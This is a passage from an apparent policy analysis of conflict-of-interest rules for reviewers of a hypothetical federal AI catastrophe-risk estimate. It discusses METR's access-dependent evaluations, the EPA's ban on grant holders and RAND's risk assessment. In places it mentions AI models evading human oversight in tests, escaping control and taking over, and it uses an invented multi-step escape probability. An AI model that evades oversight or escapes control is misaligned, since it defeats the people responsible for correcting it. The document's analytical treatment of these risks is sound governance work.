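Resigning and selling any shares therefore turns a conflict of interest into a possible bias. The senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10% would have a conflict as an outside reviewer today. If the same researcher resigned and sold any shares, the conflict would be gone, and the agency would ordinarily only have to balance the researcher's public estimate with other views on the panel. If the people who resign are mostly the most worried, former employees without conflicts will on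 average be more worried than those who stayed. An agency that filled its panel with former employees would comply with the conflict rules but still have a lopsided panel.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction. The federal rules impose no such wait on a former employee who reviews an industry-wide matter, although an agency that adapts the Academies' policy could add one. A reviewer's knowledge would go out of date during the wait. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. At that speed, a reviewer who sat out one year would miss about as much progress as one who sat out two years at the earlier rate.

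### What a stock market listing would change

If a developer listed its shares on a stock exchange, the exemption for small holdings of publicly traded stock would apply to them. Some former employees holding $25,000 or less would then no longer need a waiver to join the committee, even though they owned the same shares as before.

A change in share price could change a reviewer's status during the review. Suppose a former engineer owns 1,000 shares, which trade at $20 when he joins the committee. His $20,000 holding is exempt. If the price rises to $30, the holding is worth $30,000 and he has a disqualifying interest. He could sell 167 shares to bring his holding down to $24,990, or seek a waiver. A committee that met over several months would need to check its members' holdings more than once.

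A stock market listing would let a researcher with $2 million in shares sell them, which could matter a great deal to an outside review. An agency could hardly call a conflict unavoidable if the expert could end it by selling. The listing would not make any particular holding acceptable, because the Academies' policy has no dollar limit and refers only to "significant" stock holdings. Employees often have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell, and until then their position would be much the same as before.

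A listing would also make many more people indirect shareholders, since broad index funds would probably buy the stock. Without the exemption for diversified funds, an agency would have trouble finding a reviewer whose pension didn't create a conflict of interest.

### Professors with company grants or free computing

Section 208 would rarely stop a professor whose laboratory has a grant from OpenAI from reviewing the estimate. It treats the university's financial interests as hers, but it disqualifies her only if the estimate would have a direct and predictable effect on them. OpenAI might cut its research grants if a rule cost it $1 billion, but that is closer to speculation than to a predictable effect. She could probably join the committee without a waiver. Her position would be harder to defend if the grant agreement let OpenAI cancel the money whenever new regulation took effect.

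A professor whose research is funded by an AI developer might have a conflict as an outside reviewer, depending on the terms of the grant. Suppose two professors each receive $200,000 from a developer to study whether its models can deceive their users. The first can publish whatever she finds, but the second must get the company's approval before publishing. Because the research bears directly on the estimate, the second professor has a conflict. The first has none unless a regulation based on the estimate could affect her funding.

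Many developers provide computing instead of money, which the policy covers less explicitly. Its list of financial interests includes "research funding and other forms of research support", which seems to cover free use of a company's models, but its test for regulatory studies mentions only research funding. An agency would be sensible to apply that test to computing as well as funding, because a laboratory given $200,000 of computing does not have to buy it.

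Neither set of rules deals well with support that a company can withdraw at any time. The professor with free computing and no publishing restrictions may worry that the developer will stop providing it if she calls the agency's estimate too low. The policy addresses whether the regulation would directly affect her support, not whether the company might withdraw it because of her review.

### Outside evaluators and dependence on access

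METR's staff would face the same worry, with much more at stake. METR is funded by donations. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. It does use a significant amount of free tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. It also needs developers to give it access to nonpublic models and data.

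METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an outsider can learn this way. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, including data on training methods and computing, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR staff also got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

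In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the removed material. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. Brundage and colleagues had warned in January that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of this kind of assessment.

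Anthropic did not pay METR, but it could refuse METR access in the future. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions might affect its future access to companies. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* goes into more detail. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information for that report. Each company could leave the project before approving the use of its information, and METR would not tell the public. METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected some of its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR says it stands by its conclusions.

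Dependence on access has not kept METR from criticizing Anthropic in public. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot see which milder criticisms METR dropped. METR's own account suggests that the need for access affects which minor points an evaluator includes more than it affects the main findings, though METR has the most reason to think so.

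AP (2026) called METR an independent monitoring group. METR is independent in the Bulletin's narrow sense as long as it has no part in producing the agency's draft. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a broader standard, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that cannot do its main work without a developer's permission might struggle to meet the operational requirement.

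A METR employee could probably sit on the agency's committee without a waiver, because section 208 deals with financial interests, and the chance that Anthropic would refuse METR access next year is neither clearly financial nor predictable. But if the proposed rule made developers hire outside evaluators, it would bring work to the few organizations able to do it. Section 208 counts the interests of nonprofit employers such as METR, so its employee might then need the exemption for matters that affect a whole class of employers, and a class of three or four evaluators would be even smaller than one of five developers.

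The Academies' policy is harder to apply to an evaluator's employee. Its definition of a conflict of interest is not limited to money, so it could include the evaluator's access to AI models, but only if the committee's work could directly affect that access. An agency could decide either way. The safest course would be to allow the reviewer and disclose the free tokens and access agreements.

The rule against reviewing one's own work might be a bigger obstacle. A METR employee could review the draft if METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed were one of fifty studies behind it, but not if the agency had built its probability mainly on that estimate, because the review would then largely be an evaluation of METR's work. Yet METR's team are among the few outsiders who have seen the redacted evidence. Other reviewers would have to trust the estimate, although the Bulletin requires the agency to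 give reviewers enough information to understand how it reached its conclusions.

Even a METR employee who was eligible to serve might know things she was not allowed to say. Suppose the draft assumed that some technical bottleneck would slow AI progress, and she had seen confidential data at Anthropic that suggested otherwise. She could write that she disagreed but not explain why, and the agency would have to respond in public to an unsupported criticism. The agency could ask Anthropic to let all the reviewers see the data, but Anthropic would have good reason to refuse if one of them worked for OpenAI.

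Evaluators and developers also recruit from the same small group of people. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work. A federal reviewer in the same position would have had a current interest during the talks but not after declining the offer. The Academies make reviewers report such changes throughout their service, so a reviewer who began pursuing a job at a developer midway through a review would have to tell the agency.

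Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and that the fund choose and pay the assessors. They put each leading company's share at about $10 million to $50 million. This would deal with the financial conflict for evaluators that depend on company contracts. It would not help METR much, because METR takes no company money. METR needs access, which each developer would still control.

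### Philanthropic grants and strong public views

A researcher who lives on a philanthropic grant would usually have no financial conflict under section 208 or the Academies' policy, because a rule on frontier developers would not directly affect a typical foundation. If the foundation has a strong opinion on AI risk, the Academies would treat the researcher's association with that opinion as a possible bias.

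The answer is less certain if the foundation or its main donor owns a large stake in a developer. An employee of the foundation would have a conflict under section 208, because the statute treats an employer's investments as the employee's own. A grantee at a university would not, because the rule could affect the grantee only by changing the share price, then the foundation's wealth and then a future grant. The Academies' policy also counts the interests of people with whom a reviewer shares "substantial common financial interests", but it does not specify whether that includes a donor who pays most of a researcher's salary. METR's ban on donations from developers' employees goes further than either set of federal rules.

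An academic with a strong public view but no financial interest in AI is the easiest case for an ethics lawyer. Suppose a computer science professor has told Congress that the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 10%. She has no shares, company grants or consulting work. Section 208 does not apply to opinions, so she can join the committee. The agency would then have to consider the committee's balance, and might add someone who has argued for 0.1%.

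She could also review by letter, but under the Academies' policy, people should not serve if they are "totally committed" to a point of view and unwilling to consider contrary evidence, or if others could reasonably see them that way. The policy has no test for telling such people from those who have strong views and good reasons for them. It would be easy to exclude a professor who said in an interview that no evidence could change her mind, but few people say that.

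She might also have a conflict of interest if she led an organization that shared her view. The policy's example is the current president of a professional society that has taken the same fixed position. An ordinary member of a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development would have a possible bias, but its president might have a conflict of interest even without a salary. Serving as an expert witness in a lawsuit directly related to the regulation could create a conflict too, whichever side she appeared for.

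### Government scientists

The most obvious candidates inside the government work at the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Its scientists are regular federal employees, not special government employees or outsiders. Section 208 would apply to them on any kind of panel, but a scientist with no investments or job prospects in the industry would have no conflict under it. Who wrote the estimate matters more than these financial interests.

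If the center's own agency wrote the estimate, a scientist at the center could not review it, because the estimate would fall in the Bulletin's stricter tier. If another Commerce Department agency wrote it, the scientist could serve only under a rare exception that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must approve. If the Department of Homeland Security wrote it, the scientist could review it if they had no part in the draft. OMB says that reviewers from other agencies may have "unique or indispensable expertise". These rules are harder to apply when several departments publish an estimate together, because each could count as the sponsor.

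The Academies set three conditions for employees of a sponsoring agency, and OMB adopts them for its rare exception. The employee must have unique scientific or technical expertise, have no role in the agency's decisions or policy on the subject, and not compromise the study's independence or appear to. According to the Academies, scientists at the national laboratories often meet these conditions and senior officials do not. A researcher who only ran tests at the center might qualify, but its director probably would not.

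A federal estimate would naturally draw on the center's test results. If the draft relied heavily on them, the scientist would have the same problem as a METR employee and could not judge work that was largely the center's own. Developers also submit models for government testing voluntarily, so a government tester has some reason to stay on good terms with them, though less than a small nonprofit whose main work depends on access to their models.

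### The profiles compared

The table assumes that the estimate supports a rule on frontier developers. "Unavoidable" means that the agency has found no comparable expert without a conflict and discloses the conflict publicly.

| Expert | Special government employee on an advisory committee | Outside letter reviewer | Where the law is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at a frontier developer, with shares | Allowed only with a waiver | Barred unless unavoidable | Whether five developers are enough for the industry employee exemption |
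| Former employee, no shares | Allowed | Allowed | Whether a promise not to criticize the company is a current interest |
| Former employee, with shares | Waiver needed if unlisted; allowed up to $25,000 if listed | Barred if the holding is significant, unless unavoidable | How much stock is "significant" |
| Professor with a company grant or free computing | Usually allowed | Allowed if the rule could not affect the support and the company does not control the research | Whether free computing counts as research funding |
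| Staff member of an evaluator such as METR | Usually allowed | Allowed with disclosure, unless reviewing the evaluator's own work | Whether dependence on access is a conflict |
| Researcher on a philanthropic grant | Allowed | Allowed | Whether a donor's stake in a developer counts |
| Unpaid academic with a strong public view | Allowed | Usually allowed | When commitment to a view becomes disqualifying |
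| Scientist at the Commerce Department's AI testing center | Does not apply to a regular employee | Reviews as a federal employee; allowed if another department wrote the estimate | Who the sponsor is when several departments publish together |

An agency could use this table to form a six-person committee that needs no waivers. It might choose a former OpenAI researcher who has sold her shares, a professor with an unrestricted Google grant, a METR employee, a researcher on a philanthropic grant, a professor who has testified that the risk is above 10%, and a statistician. A developer could complain that four of the six were likely to favor a high estimate and that none had worked with the newest models as a developer's employee. If the agency replaced the METR employee with a safety researcher from Anthropic, it would need a waiver for her shares, and the complaints would come from the developers'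 critics instead.

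## Excluding reviewers with financial ties, or disclosing and balancing them

People disagree about whether experts with financial ties to the companies an agency may regulate should serve on its review panel, so the agency could hardly avoid complaints from both sides. Some would exclude these experts. Others would let some of them serve, but would disclose their ties and add reviewers with opposing views. Most of the evidence comes from panels on drugs, chemicals and crops, where people have argued about this for decades.

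### The case for exclusion

In the invented example, five frontier developers would pay $5 billion if the agency kept its 1% estimate and adopted the rule. People who favor exclusion think nobody who takes money from those companies should help review that estimate. They consider disclosure inadequate because it warns readers that the advice may be biased but does not tell them how much or on which points, and the agency may already have acted on the advice by the time they are warned.

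*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) to the European Commission, argued that experts with conflicts of interest should be kept off the panel that would help enforce the EU's AI Act. ICCL quoted David Michaels, who once ran the US workplace safety agency: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." It argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, and that the Commission could not manage the resulting conflicts. It also warned that a developer could ask a court to overturn an unwelcome decision because the panel was not impartial. ICCL did not expect a shortage of experts, since it said European governments already fund the best academics. If there were a shortage, it would put experts with conflicts on a separate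 advisory forum.

The best-known attempt to count such conflicts is *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at the National Academies*, which Goozner and Maudlin (2006) wrote for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American health advocacy group. They searched public sources for financial ties between 320 members of 21 National Academies committees and companies or industry groups in the previous five years. They counted a tie as a direct conflict if the company or industry had a stake in the committee's subject.

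They found that 56 members (18%) had direct conflicts and 136 (43%) had ties to some company, whether or not it was related to the subject. They classed 66 members as pro-industry because of their jobs, long-term financial relationships, writings, think-tank memberships or court testimony, and linked only nine to environmental or public interest groups. The Academies' website had mentioned the relevant industry ties in 46% of cases.

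Goozner and Maudlin did not choose the committees at random, and most of the committees dealt with health or environmental regulation, where companies have a lot at stake, so the 18% may be too high for the Academies as a whole. It may be too low for the 21 committees, because CSPI could not see members' confidential disclosure forms. The comparison of 66 with nine is also uneven, because a scientist could count as pro-industry based on published writings alone, while one who had argued for strict regulation might not count on the other side without being close to a campaign group.

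Goozner and Maudlin did not assess the quality of the committees' reports. Goozner acknowledged to Schmidt (2006), in *Research Issues*, that the investigation had found no evidence that industry ties distorted the Academies' conclusions, but he asked whether the ties made committees less bold. That could matter for an AI estimate, because if cautious reviewers persuaded the agency to replace "1%" with "a low probability", the agency would have no benefit figure to compare with the $5 billion cost.

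CSPI also objected that the Academies relied on members to report their own ties. In 2004 the Academies told critics that a member of their panel on perchlorate, a rocket fuel chemical, no longer worked for industry. He then turned out to be an author of a new report, commissioned by Defense Department contractors, that called trace amounts harmless. The Academies made him resign.

Krimsky and Schwab, in *Conflicts of interest among committee members* (2017), checked one Academies panel, which wrote a 2016 report on genetically engineered crops. The Academies had found no conflicts among the panel's 20 members. Krimsky and Schwab found financial conflicts for six, counting ties from the three years before the panel's study began and setting no minimum value. These broader definitions explain part of the difference, but five of the six held patents or patent applications in the field, which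 Krimsky and Schwab thought would count as current interests even under the Academies' policy. Schwab disclosed working for the campaign group Food & Water Watch, and Krimsky disclosed being an unpaid board member of the Council for Responsible Genetics.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argued for exclusion in a December 2021 letter to the Academies' president. Its main example was a 14-member committee on drug companies that sold intravenous drugs in oversized vials and charged patients for the unused part. The committee advised Congress not to make the companies refund the money. The Academies had disclosed two members' conflicts as unavoidable, but POGO found that at least seven more members had current or past ties to drug companies that the committee's report did not mention. One was a paid expert witness for Merck, which makes such drugs, while he served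 on the committee.

POGO argued that past ties matter because people may hope for more work from a former sponsor, feel indebted to it or identify with it. It wanted the Academies to bar anyone who had a relevant tie in the previous ten years, and to count shareholdings of any size. For AI, a ten-year window would come close to a permanent ban on insiders. Anthropic, for example, was founded in 2021, so the window would exclude everyone who has ever worked there.

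In practice, both American groups were asking for exclusion as the normal rule, but neither proposed an absolute ban. POGO would allow exceptions if the Academies disclosed and explained each one. CSPI would let a scientist with a conflict serve if the Academies published a waiver before the first meeting. It would also limit each committee to three scientists with extensive industry ties and match them with at least as many "public health-oriented" scientists.

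There is less evidence about AI itself. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. They showed the experts a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Experts named agenda-setting, which means steering officials toward some problems and away from others, in 15 interviews. They named lobbying and other advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and companies' control of information about their own models in 9. Most worried that company influence would lead to weak regulation or none.

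The study supports the claim that companies try to influence the experts an agency might consult, but it does not measure how often they succeed. The sample was small and not random, and Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone who was working for a company that builds general-purpose models at the time. Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US AI policy.

One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, said that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying people to change their minds. If this is common, it complicates the argument for exclusion, because a company grant is mainly a sign of what a professor already thought, and barring the professor removes an opinion that the money didn't distort. But the grants would still have helped make that opinion more common among the prominent experts from whom an agency chooses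 its reviewers.

### The case for disclosure and balance

Those who favor disclosing and balancing financial ties argue that someone who has never seen how developers test their models will miss some of the draft's mistakes, however independent they are. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ranks expertise above the other considerations for this reason, and it expects reviewers with competing scientific views to produce a sharper review. It notes that the Academies recruit reviewers with strong opinions to test their reports before publication. A reviewer who thinks a 1% estimate is absurdly high will search hard for the weakest step in the agency's model, and one who thinks it is too low will search for dangers the agency left out.

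Reviewers also only advise, which is why, according to Goozner and Maudlin, the Academies did not check the outside reviewers of their own reports for individual conflicts. OMB told agencies to apply the Academies' committee policy to reviewers, so an outside reviewer of an AI catastrophe estimate would face a stricter check than the Academies' own reviewers did in 2006.

When CSPI published its study, the Academies replied that CSPI's definition of a conflict would make it nearly impossible to recruit qualified experts. Their spokesman, Bill Kearney, told Schmidt that the definition excluded people with no financial stake in a study's outcome. In his view, a past tie mattered only if it revealed a distinct bias, in which case the Academies could add a member with the opposite view.

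CSPI's figures suggest that "nearly impossible" was too strong. CSPI found no direct conflict for 264 of the 320 members, or about 82%, so most of the people the Academies chose could have served under a rule excluding direct conflicts. The claim is more plausible for AI, because so many of the field's experts work for companies or receive money from them.

According to Schmidt, Dan Greenbaum, who ran the Health Effects Institute and had served on Academies committees, worried that CSPI's definition would exclude excellent, impartial scientists and that publishing more about members' finances would intrude on their privacy. But he thought CSPI was right to push for information about conflicts earlier in the selection process.

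Disclosure can work only if readers see it. Until 2017 the Academies published committee members' conflicts online but not in their reports. That May, according to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*, their president announced that the reports would include the disclosures and that staff would follow the same conflict policy as committee members. The Academies were also considering whether to count past ties and change their dollar limits.

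Even after the Academies moved disclosures into their reports, they could leave out ties that they did not regard as conflicts. This is probably why their 2021 report on drug vials disclosed two members' conflicts but left out the ties of seven others. According to POGO, a new policy in September 2021 requires the Academies to disclose relevant relationships from the past five years, although past relationships still do not disqualify anyone.

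The 2021 policy is looser in other ways. It exempts any financial asset worth less than $15,000, and POGO pointed out that this applies to each holding separately. A reviewer with $14,000 of stock in each of five developers could therefore hold $70,000 in stock without having a conflict under the policy. The policy also exempts research support that a company awards on merit without restricting the research or its publication. If an agency adopted this version, a professor with an unrestricted grant from OpenAI would probably have no conflict even if the proposed rule could affect the grant.

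### The EPA's ban on its own grant holders

In October 2017, Scott Pruitt, the administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from serving on the agency's advisory committees, arguing that advisers should be financially independent of the agency they advise. In *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017), the EPA calculated that members of three of its 22 committees had received more than $77 million in grants over three years while serving. The ban did not apply to state, tribal or local governments with EPA grants, and it did not cover advisers paid by companies that the EPA regulates.

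Before the ban, the EPA used disclosure and recusal. Its ethics officials checked committee members' financial forms and reviewed each committee activity for possible conflicts. Members stepped aside when a committee discussed their own research, and the public minutes recorded each recusal. The ban also conflicted with the Bulletin's lenient treatment of competitive grants.

Grant holders had to choose between their research money and their seats. In March 2018 the EPA gave that choice to Peter Adams, a chemical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who served on a panel on particulate air pollution. He kept his grant, and the EPA ended his service. The Hill's *EPA won't defend policy blocking grantees from serving on boards* reports that the EPA dismissed several scientists and did not renew the terms of others, and that the ban tilted the committees toward industry. Harvard Environmental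 & Energy Law Program's *DC Circuit Weighs in on EPA's Science Mandates* describes a dramatic fall in the number of academic members. The ban was probably not the only cause, because when Pruitt announced it he also said he would rotate members more often and appoint more state and local officials.

A group of former federal officials argued in court that banning EPA grant recipients from the agency's advisory committees would deprive it of its best advisers. EPA grants are highly competitive, so the scientists who win them are likely to be leaders in their fields. The EPA also funds work on newly recognized problems, and the scientists it funds become the specialists on them, as Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) explains. Similarly, researchers funded by AI developers to test the newest models become the specialists on those models.

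One of the former officials was David Michaels, whom ICCL later quoted in support of eliminating conflicts. The two positions are compatible if the objection is to money from regulated companies and not to research funding in general. ICCL counted on publicly funded academics to fill the EU panel. A frontier developer could answer, as Pruitt did, that a scientist can depend on an agency as much as on a company.

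Opponents challenged the ban in three lawsuits. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, Denise Cote (2020), a federal judge in New York, ruled in February 2020 that the ban was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that the agency had not given adequate reasons for it. She found that the EPA had not explained why its old system of reviews and recusals was no longer good enough, or cited any example of a grant holder giving biased advice. It also had not considered what share of committee members held grants, or whether removing them would leave committees whose members all had similar backgrounds. Cote struck down the ban in April.

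Lower courts had dismissed the other two lawsuits on the grounds that judges could not review the ban, but appeals courts revived both. In the more informative ruling, on April 21, 2020, Judge Tatel (2020) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that the EPA had failed to consider how the ban would affect its legal duty to use the best available science. But the court did not accept that the ban was illegal merely because it was stricter than the government-wide ethics standards (*Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, Justia, 2020).

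In June, EPA (2020) announced that it would not appeal the New York ruling and would return to its earlier policies. It accepted that any future blanket ban on grant holders should be issued as a formal ethics regulation, with the agreement of the Office of Government Ethics. But the scientists who had lost their seats did not automatically get them back. In July the agency said it did not have to revisit the membership of existing committees, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Says It's Not Required to Review Science Panel Membership* (2020) reported.

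The courts left open whether grant holders are biased, but they required an agency to explain why it was excluding a whole class of experts and to consider what it would lose by doing so. An agency that barred reviewers with money from frontier developers could justify the exclusion more easily than the EPA could, since the Bulletin already directs agencies to scrutinize ties to regulated companies. The agency would still be wise to work out how many qualified reviewers the bar would remove. To apply a blanket ban to advisory committee members, it would probably also need the agreement of the Office of Government Ethics.

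### Two panels for the invented example

The two approaches would produce very different panels for the $5 billion rule. In the table, the exclusion column applies POGO's proposed rules without exceptions. The other column assumes the agency discloses every tie and obtains any waiver it needs.

| Candidate | Exclusion | Disclosure and balance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at Anthropic, with shares | No | Yes, if the agency shows that it needs her |
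| Former OpenAI researcher who has sold her shares | No, until ten years after leaving | Yes |
| Professor with an unrestricted Google grant | No | Yes |
| METR employee | Probably not, because of free tokens and access to models | Yes |
| Researcher on a philanthropic grant | Yes, unless the funder has a stake in a developer | Yes |
| Professor who has testified that the risk is above 10% | Yes | Yes, with someone who has argued for 0.1% |
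| Statistician with no ties to AI | Yes | Yes |

Only three of the six people on the committee that needed no waivers would pass POGO's test: the researcher on a philanthropic grant, the professor who testified and the statistician. The agency might fill the other three seats with a computer scientist who has only had government grants, an economist who studies regulation and a security specialist from a national laboratory. Developers and their critics would then have no grounds to accuse any of the six of taking a rival developer's money or working for the industry.

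However, nobody on this panel would have worked inside a frontier developer or seen an unreleased model. Suppose the 1% estimate is based largely on a test in which AI models evaded human oversight, and the company that ran the test has since found a flaw that it hasn't published. The panel might endorse a number that any of the company's safety staff could have corrected. The estimate could also be too low if newer models had done worse on the test and only insiders knew.

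An agency that excluded reviewers with financial ties could still invite developers' staff to speak to the panel and answer questions, much as ICCL would use its advisory forum. POGO would require such speakers to disclose their ties. The panel would hear from insiders without letting them write the review. But it would have to know what to ask, and a company that had found a flaw would not have to mention it.

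The other panel might consist of the Anthropic researcher, the former OpenAI researcher, the METR employee, the professor who testified, an academic who has argued for 0.1% and the statistician. This panel would be much better at spotting technical errors, but it could lose some of that advantage because the agency would have to keep OpenAI's confidential test results from the Anthropic researcher. If the panel recommended a lower figure, critics would say that Anthropic had protected itself from a billion-dollar bill. The agency could reduce this suspicion by publishing each reviewer's comments under their name.

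An AI panel would be harder to balance than the panels CSPI studied. A consultant to a chemical company is likely to play down the danger of its chemicals, so adding a public health scientist can balance the panel. An AI company employee's leaning is often unclear. The senior Anthropic researcher who put the risk of human extinction above 10% works for a company that would lose money under the rule. Pairing that researcher with a campaigner for AI regulation might put two people on the same side.

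Matching reviewers by employer would also use up seats. Under CSPI's formula, an agency that appointed three people with industry ties to a six-person panel would have to give the other three seats to scientists from the opposing side. That would leave no room for the statistician, who is best placed to check the calculation, unless the statistician counted as one of those scientists. The agency would do better to balance reviewers by what they have said about the probability of catastrophe.

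### The facts in dispute

The two sides disagree partly about values, such as how much an agency should give up to look impartial, but much of their disagreement is about facts. The most important factual question is whether money changes a reviewer's conclusions, and whether the effect persists after the reviewer discloses the payment. If experts paid by a company would have reached the same conclusions anyway, excluding them deprives the agency of their knowledge and only makes the review look more impartial. If the money shifts their conclusions, an agency that relies on disclosure has to guess the size of the shift and may not even know its direction.

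They also disagree about how many qualified reviewers would remain. Kearney thought a strict definition would leave the Academies almost nobody to appoint, while ICCL thought the European Commission would have no difficulty finding people. Neither gave a count. An agency could settle this for its own estimate by listing everyone it considers qualified, removing those each definition would exclude, and seeing which kinds of expertise were left.

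It is harder to find out how much insiders' knowledge matters. A developer's employee might know something that would move the estimate from 1% to 0.1%, or might know little more than a careful outsider could learn from published tests. If the knowledge matters, the choice between the two panels depends on whether outsiders can get it by questioning insiders, or whether insiders have to be on the panel to notice what the draft has missed.

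## Choosing reviewers from outside AI

An agency could avoid much of the argument over financial ties by picking reviewers who do not work on AI, such as statisticians, risk analysts, scientists who have assessed other hazards, and specialists in expert elicitation (carefully questioning experts to obtain probabilities). Because no AI catastrophe has happened, the agency cannot count past cases, and its draft will consist mostly of judgments that somebody collected, weighted and combined. People who study that process can tell whether the agency did it properly. Few of them would gain or lose much from a rule on frontier developers, though the agency would still have to ask what shares they own.

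### RAND's 2024 assessment

The closest real case is the assessment of global catastrophic risk that RAND prepared for the Department of Homeland Security, through a research center it runs for the department under contract. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate the assessment. RAND announced the result in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, a newsletter dated October 31, 2024.

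*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It gives figures for hazards that have left a natural record, with a supervolcano eruption about once in 15,000 years and an impact from an asteroid big enough to devastate the whole world about once in 10 million years.

Willis and colleagues gave no figure of their own for AI and called the likelihood "deeply uncertain". In technical use, this means that analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which models describe the problem, which probabilities to put into them, or how to value the outcomes. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe and little rigorous modeling. They saw "no compelling evidence" that AI could take control from humans within 30 years, and thought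 the chance over a century could not be known.

They did not focus on probabilities for two reasons. They expected elicitation to fall short for very new or poorly understood risks, and would have had low confidence in a probability from any source. They also thought ranking such different dangers by probability would hide more than it showed. Instead, they described how each disaster might unfold, its effects, possible responses and the quality of the evidence.

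Specialists in elicitation might answer that people use their methods because data are missing. An agency writing a rule also has less freedom than RAND had, because it must compare the rule's benefits with its cost. In the invented example, at $13 million a life, the benefits of the $5 billion rule exceed its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above about 0.38%, so the agency could ask reviewers only whether the evidence supports a probability higher than that. Answering this requires less precision than defending an estimate of 1%, though a reviewer who agreed with RAND might still refuse to answer.

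### RAND's reviewers and funders

Willis and colleagues thank Debra Knopman and Baruch Fischhoff for their feedback during peer review but do not give their fields or employers. Fischhoff is a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for his research on how people judge risk. Knopman is a longtime RAND researcher and former RAND vice president whose field is water and environmental policy. Neither made a career in AI, so RAND's review was close to what advocates of outside reviewers would want, although two people had to cover six very different hazards.

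The National Academies' policy bars people from reviewing work that their immediate employer produced, so an agency applying it could not have used Knopman as a reviewer if she was still on RAND's staff in 2024. Research organizations often ask their own staff to review reports, and RAND was free to do so unless the Bulletin applied.

It is debatable whether the Bulletin applied to the report. The Bulletin covers only official views, and the report carries a notice that its results "do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy". On the other hand, Congress ordered the assessment and the department paid for it. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, described the department as its publisher. If the department gave Congress the report as its own answer to the statute, it could hardly claim that the report expressed no official view. The Bulletin would then have required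 the department to publish its instructions to the reviewers and their comments.

The department paid for the assessment, and RAND's homeland security division carried it out. Philanthropists support a different RAND division, Global and Emerging Risks, which works on AI. The supporters RAND lists for that division include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The two divisions share some people. Nidhi Kalra, one of the two researchers responsible for the AI chapter, is now listed as a center director in Global and Emerging Risks. The chapter dismissed takeover scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles", which is hard to explain if these donors wanted a frightening answer.

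### Which parts of the review need AI knowledge

Suppose the agency in the invented example reached its 1% estimate by multiplying three judgments: a 50% chance that companies will build models capable of causing such a disaster, a 10% chance that one of those models will escape human control, and a 20% chance that the escape will kill a million people. It then assumed that the rule would cut that risk by a tenth. The work of checking this draft can be divided roughly as follows.

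| Part of the draft | What a reviewer would ask | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Do the three judgments fit together, so that multiplying them makes sense? | Statistician |
| Elicitation | Did the wording, or the choice of experts, push the answers up or down? | Elicitation specialist |
| Aggregation | Why did the agency combine the experts' answers in this way? | Statistician |
| Uncertainty | Does the draft show how far from 1% the truth could be? | Risk analyst |
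| Threat model | Is the 10% reasonable, and has the agency left out other routes to disaster? | AI specialist |
| Capability trend | Is the 50% reasonable? | AI specialist |
| Deaths after an escape | Is the 20% reasonable? | AI specialist with experts on weapons, disease or infrastructure |
| Safeguards | Would the rule add much to what developers already do? | AI specialist with a regulatory economist |

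A statistician could find a serious error without knowing anything about AI. The 10% must be the chance of escape among models capable of causing the disaster. If the agency asked its experts about AI models in general, the 1% is wrong even though the multiplication is correct.

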